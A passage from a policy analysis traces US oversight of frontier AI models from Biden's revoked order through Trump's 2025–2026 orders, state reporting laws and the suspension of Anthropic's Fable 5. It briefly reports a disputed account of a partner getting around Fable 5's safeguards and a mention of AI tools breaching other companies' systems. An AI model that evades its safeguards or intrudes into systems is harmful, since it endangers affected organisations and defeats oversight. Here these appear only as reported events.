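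Nelson said the January 23 order was "backward looking" because agencies would spend their time reviewing programs that already helped people. The 60-day revision, due by March 24, 2025, would show whose rights and safety the administration thought worth protecting.

Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation favored regulation but thought discrimination by AI systems depended less on federal orders than some other supporters did. He told the Washington Examiner that bias comes mostly from the historical data used in training, and that companies have their own reasons to remove it because a discriminatory product embarrasses them. He still thought federal standards would help them do it better and more cheaply.

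### The government's view of frontier models

Section 4.2 of the order, which focused on dangerous AI capabilities, mattered more to people concerned about catastrophic risk. Yet the AI safety organizations that commented reacted more calmly than the rights and consumer groups.

Americans for Responsible Innovation said on January 20 that the revocation ended the requirement to share safety test results, but did not condemn the move. In a longer analysis later that month, the group called the immediate impact "limited" and was more worried about the AI Safety Institute. It wrote that closing the institute, the main federal body for testing and understanding frontier models, would leave a vacuum that hurt both industry and the public. The Council on Foreign Relations also wanted a stronger institute, partly to check that commercial models did not make it easier for adversaries to design biological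 weapons. Lawfare's summary of Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, described the revocation as reversing the creation of infrastructure for testing frontier models. This overstated the effect, because the institute was still operating.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #46*, of January 23, called the revocation Trump's most significant official action on AI so far and offered no opinion on it. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, was just as neutral the next day. Its *Biden's Final AI Flurry Raises Important Questions for President Trump to Answer* (2025) put six questions to the new administration, including how cloud providers should respond to foreign customers training large models and who would ensure that large developers promptly reported cyber incidents. None of the six was about whether American developers should go on reporting dangerous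 capabilities.

In *AI #100*, his roundup for that week, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2025) led with DeepSeek's R1 and wrote that it was "at least non-crazy" to call its release the most important event of January 20. He mentioned the revocation briefly later in the introduction. The Associated Press, Axios, Bloomberg and Washington Examiner reports on the revocation do not mention the Future of Life Institute or Encode, which campaign for AI safety rules, or the AI policy writer Dean Ball, though all three may have responded elsewhere.

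These groups were probably restrained partly because they still hoped to influence the administration. The Center for AI Policy ended its post by saying it looked forward to working with Trump's officials. The groups also wanted to protect things Trump had not yet touched, including the institute and the limits on chip exports.

Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, gave the clearest defense of government monitoring, although he disliked Biden's order. He told the Washington Examiner that the order had created vague and burdensome rules and that regulating AI as a category was premature. But he considered "basic monitoring and oversight capacity for the top AI labs" essential for national security. Wang also called for testing frontier models. Some of the support for Trump's decision was thus compatible with keeping much of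 what section 4.2 was meant to do, if the government could find a better way to do it.

### Predictions

The Council on Foreign Relations described three possible outcomes of the review without choosing among them. Trump could keep the parts that supported American leadership and cut those that imposed burdens, repeal everything and start again, or repeal the policies and let each agency decide for itself. Several commentators were more willing to make predictions, though they usually qualified them with "likely" or "may".

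| Source and date | Prediction | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Frazier, January 21 | A new Trump order on AI would likely omit safeguards on privacy, misinformation and bias | The text of the order |
| Clougherty Jones in Tech Brew, January 22 | States might re-create Biden's order in their own laws | Whether a state makes frontier developers report on safety |
| Venkatasubramanian in IAPP, January 21–23 | Companies would feel freer to pause safety measures and might resist working with safety institutes abroad | Changes in developers' safety practices and testing agreements |
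| Mintz, January 24 | The administration might not finalize the BIS reporting rule and might target anti-discrimination guidance | Whether BIS issues a final rule, and which guidance agencies withdraw |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, January 23–29 | The BIS rule was unlikely to survive in its current form, and the AI Safety Institute would at least get a new name | The fate of the draft and the institute's name |

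Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who had worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, expected companies to stop some of their safety practices. This prediction is hard to check because companies rarely announce such changes. He also expected more attempts to water down the European Union's forthcoming guidance on its AI Act. The industry had long argued that companies could adopt many principles of AI governance voluntarily, and he called the period after the revocation "a live experiment" in whether they would.

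## What replaced the order, from January 23, 2025 to December 2026

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. Section 5 required three White House advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order and identify any that might stand in the way of "America's global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, and meanwhile grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed.

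Trump did not tell the advisers to publish their findings. There is no official list of which programs survived, so each has to be checked separately.

### What became of the surviving programs

On April 3, 2025, ten days after its deadline, OMB replaced both of its memoranda with M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. OMB kept more of the Biden-era system than the January rhetoric suggested. Agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers, publish inventories of their AI systems, test "high-impact" systems before using them, and stop using any that fell short of minimum standards. OMB removed most of the specific instructions on discrimination.

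In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation and censorship in the name of national security. CAISI was to be the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing and to focus on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the risks of foreign AI systems. It remained responsible for testing frontier models.

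Neither of the two proposed reporting rules, for developers and for cloud providers, appears to have been finalized or formally withdrawn. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) described federal policy as largely voluntary and asked whether Congress should require testing before release.

Other programs fared differently:

- BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, the export rule that had worried lawyers in January. That rule had also put the weights of some advanced models under export control.
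- Trump revoked Biden's order on data centers on federal land in July 2025, six months after telling reporters that he would not. He issued his own order on speeding up data center permits the same day.
- The National AI Research Resource had support in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for putting it on a lasting footing.
- On AI in defense and intelligence, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on June 5, 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff.

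### Testing in the AI Action Plan

Executive Order 14179 had also called for an action plan within 180 days, and the White House published the plan on July 23, 2025. Most of it concerned faster building and lighter regulation, but one part covered the dangers of frontier models. CAISI was to work with developers to evaluate these models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons. It was also to examine Chinese models, and agencies were to recruit more AI researchers for this work.

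The plan reflected much of the reasoning behind section 4.2, that the government needs to know what the strongest models can do. But it did not restore the duty to report, so developers could still withhold their test results under federal law.

### Reporting duties return in state law

California filled part of the gap in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and uses the same threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 operations of training compute. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect unreleased model weights, and a report with each new frontier model they release. They must also regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and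 report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

Section 4.2 of Biden's order had companies report information to the Commerce Department in confidence, while California makes them publish much of it. But the order went further than either state by also requiring developers to announce training runs in advance and owners of large computing clusters to report those clusters.

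Trump had moved against state regulation shortly before Hochul signed, with Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he mistakenly said that he had revoked his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry" under Executive Order 14179. He had revoked Biden's order three days before that, in Executive Order 14148.

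The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" laws, and states with laws on the list would lose some of their remaining federal broadband money. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. Trump also asked advisers to draft legislation overriding conflicting state laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety and a state's own use of AI.

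Two provisions concern safety reporting. Commerce's list had to include laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information. A developer could make that argument against SB 53. The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. Trump was asking a different agency to consider a new federal reporting regime less than a year after he ended the previous one, mainly to displace state regulation.

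Trump's order left both states' laws in place because an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

### From a shelved draft to the June 2026 order

Federal policy changed course after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so capable at hacking that the company held it back from general release. At the time, the government relied on voluntary agreements for access to new models. NIST, which houses CAISI, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service noted that the agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests.

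The White House drafted an order that would have gone further, but Trump called off the signing on May 21, according to binarybreakaway's (2026) *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the decision to concerns that the order could make the US less competitive. The draft was also voluntary. It would have asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before public release, and industry representatives had argued that such a long period would slow them down, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

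Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a system that would work as follows:

1. The government develops a classified test of how good AI models are at cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".
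2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure against attack.

The order's text counts the 30 days from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before its public release. Many reports, including *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026), instead describe the 30 days as falling before public release.

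The order does not mention CAISI, and Commerce, through NIST, is only one of the offices to be consulted. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objected that this left the government's established model testers in a supporting role behind intelligence and cyber-defense agencies, and recommended that CAISI lead the evaluations.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a legal publication, noted that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement through this order anyway, because it did not invoke a statute that would allow it. But the disclaimer covers only that section. Elsewhere in the order, Trump preserved agencies' existing powers under other laws, and ten days later Commerce used one of them.

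### The export-control letter of June 12

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

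The two sides disagree about what prompted the directive. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relates the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards, and that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and acted only after Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much smaller problem. According to the statement, the method essentially amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find.

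Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. The administration had been fighting Anthropic in court over its attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter. Without the technical evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the danger justified the response. By Anthropic's account, the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, so cooperating with the testers did not protect the company from a recall.

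Rozenshtein, a law professor, called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The letter was issued under rules run by BIS, the bureau that had surveyed developers in 2024. The rules let BIS tell a single company, without advance notice or public comment, that it needs a license for a particular export.

The legal question is whether letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. But a chatbot user never receives the model's weights or code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and has held that potential access to technology alone is not a release. Commerce could answer that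 a foreign lab can copy a model's abilities by training its own model on that model's answers (distillation). The essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rules exempt machine-readable software, even though experts can sometimes recover the source code from it.

Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in a set of countries that includes Russia and China, yet it barred foreigners of every nationality. Putting the models on the export-control list might have been clearer, but the category that would have covered their weights came from the Biden rule that Trump's BIS had rescinded.

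Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was plausible, particularly for model weights and perhaps for specific dangerous outputs, but doubted that it covered all remote use. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. The objections seem strong as applied to ordinary users and weaker as applied to foreign employees who handle the weights. BIS had a stronger formal legal basis for its 2024 survey under the Defense Production Act.

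At least one company sued, on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick said in a post that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened the model to around 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI, however, wrote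 that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, and that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The administration finished the voluntary framework at the start of August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. A White House official told Reuters that the administration had settled the details of tests of models' hacking abilities (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The official did not explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results.

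The White House did not publish the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to obtain the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but in early November The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had later declined to produce key documents.

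### Is this licensing?

In *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Because the framework was secret, outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Conner made the case more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Conner argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI could hardly treat a request as optional. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants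 Congress to write the rules and courts to review the decisions.

The view has support on the right as well as among Trump's opponents. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, had described the June order as involuntary preapproval in practice on the day GPT-5.6 went to its first users.

The events of June and early July support this reading. A cabinet secretary spoke of approving a model, and OpenAI waited for permission it did not legally need. But the public evidence does not establish that a lasting licensing system exists. Such a system normally has a rule that applies to everyone, whereas Commerce sent a binding order about two models from one company, after their launch, and withdrew it within three weeks. The framework might show whether developers now routinely need approval, but the administration has kept it secret.

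### The 2023 and 2026 arrangements compared

The 2026 arrangements have two parts: the voluntary framework and the power that Commerce used against Anthropic. The framework column below is based on the June order because the finished framework is unpublished.

| | Biden's order, section 4.2 | Voluntary framework, 2026 | Export-control letter, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, and owners of large clusters | Developers who take part, if the NSA designates their model | Anthropic, for two named models |
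| What is handed over | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model itself | Nothing; the company had to cut off foreign users |
| When | During planning and training, whether or not the model is released | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | After launch, with immediate effect |
| Legal power | Defense Production Act | No specific statute cited | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations |
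| Compulsory? | Yes, though developers only ever had to answer one survey | No, on paper | Yes |

In some ways the government gets more under the 2026 framework, because testers with access to a model can run their own experiments, whereas in 2024 Commerce had to rely on what developers reported. But the framework applies later in a model's development and covers less. The NSA's designation depends only on cyber abilities, while Biden's order also covered help with biological weapons and models that evade human control. The 30 days are also counted back from a planned release, so a developer that keeps a powerful model for its own use may never reach that stage.

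Developers also have less certainty. In 2023 they could use a published formula to work out whether they had to report, but in 2026 the threshold depends on a classified test, so they have to ask.

Most of the predictions from January 2025 were correct. Frazier expected Trump's replacement order to omit safeguards on privacy, misinformation and bias. The order, issued two days later, omitted them, and the only bias it mentioned was "ideological bias". Clougherty Jones thought states might re-create Biden's order, and California and New York brought back much of its safety reporting. Mintz doubted that BIS would finish its rule and expected the administration to target anti-discrimination guidance, which OMB cut back within three months. Americans for Responsible Innovation was right about the institute's new name and, as far as anyone can tell, about the BIS draft.

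Venkatasubramanian's forecast that companies would relax their safety measures and resist working with foreign safety institutes is harder to judge. Anthropic had Britain's AI Security Institute test Fable's safeguards before launch, which is evidence against the second part, but it is only one company. If such cooperation does shrink, the US government may be the cause rather than the developers, depending on what the framework says about sharing models abroad.
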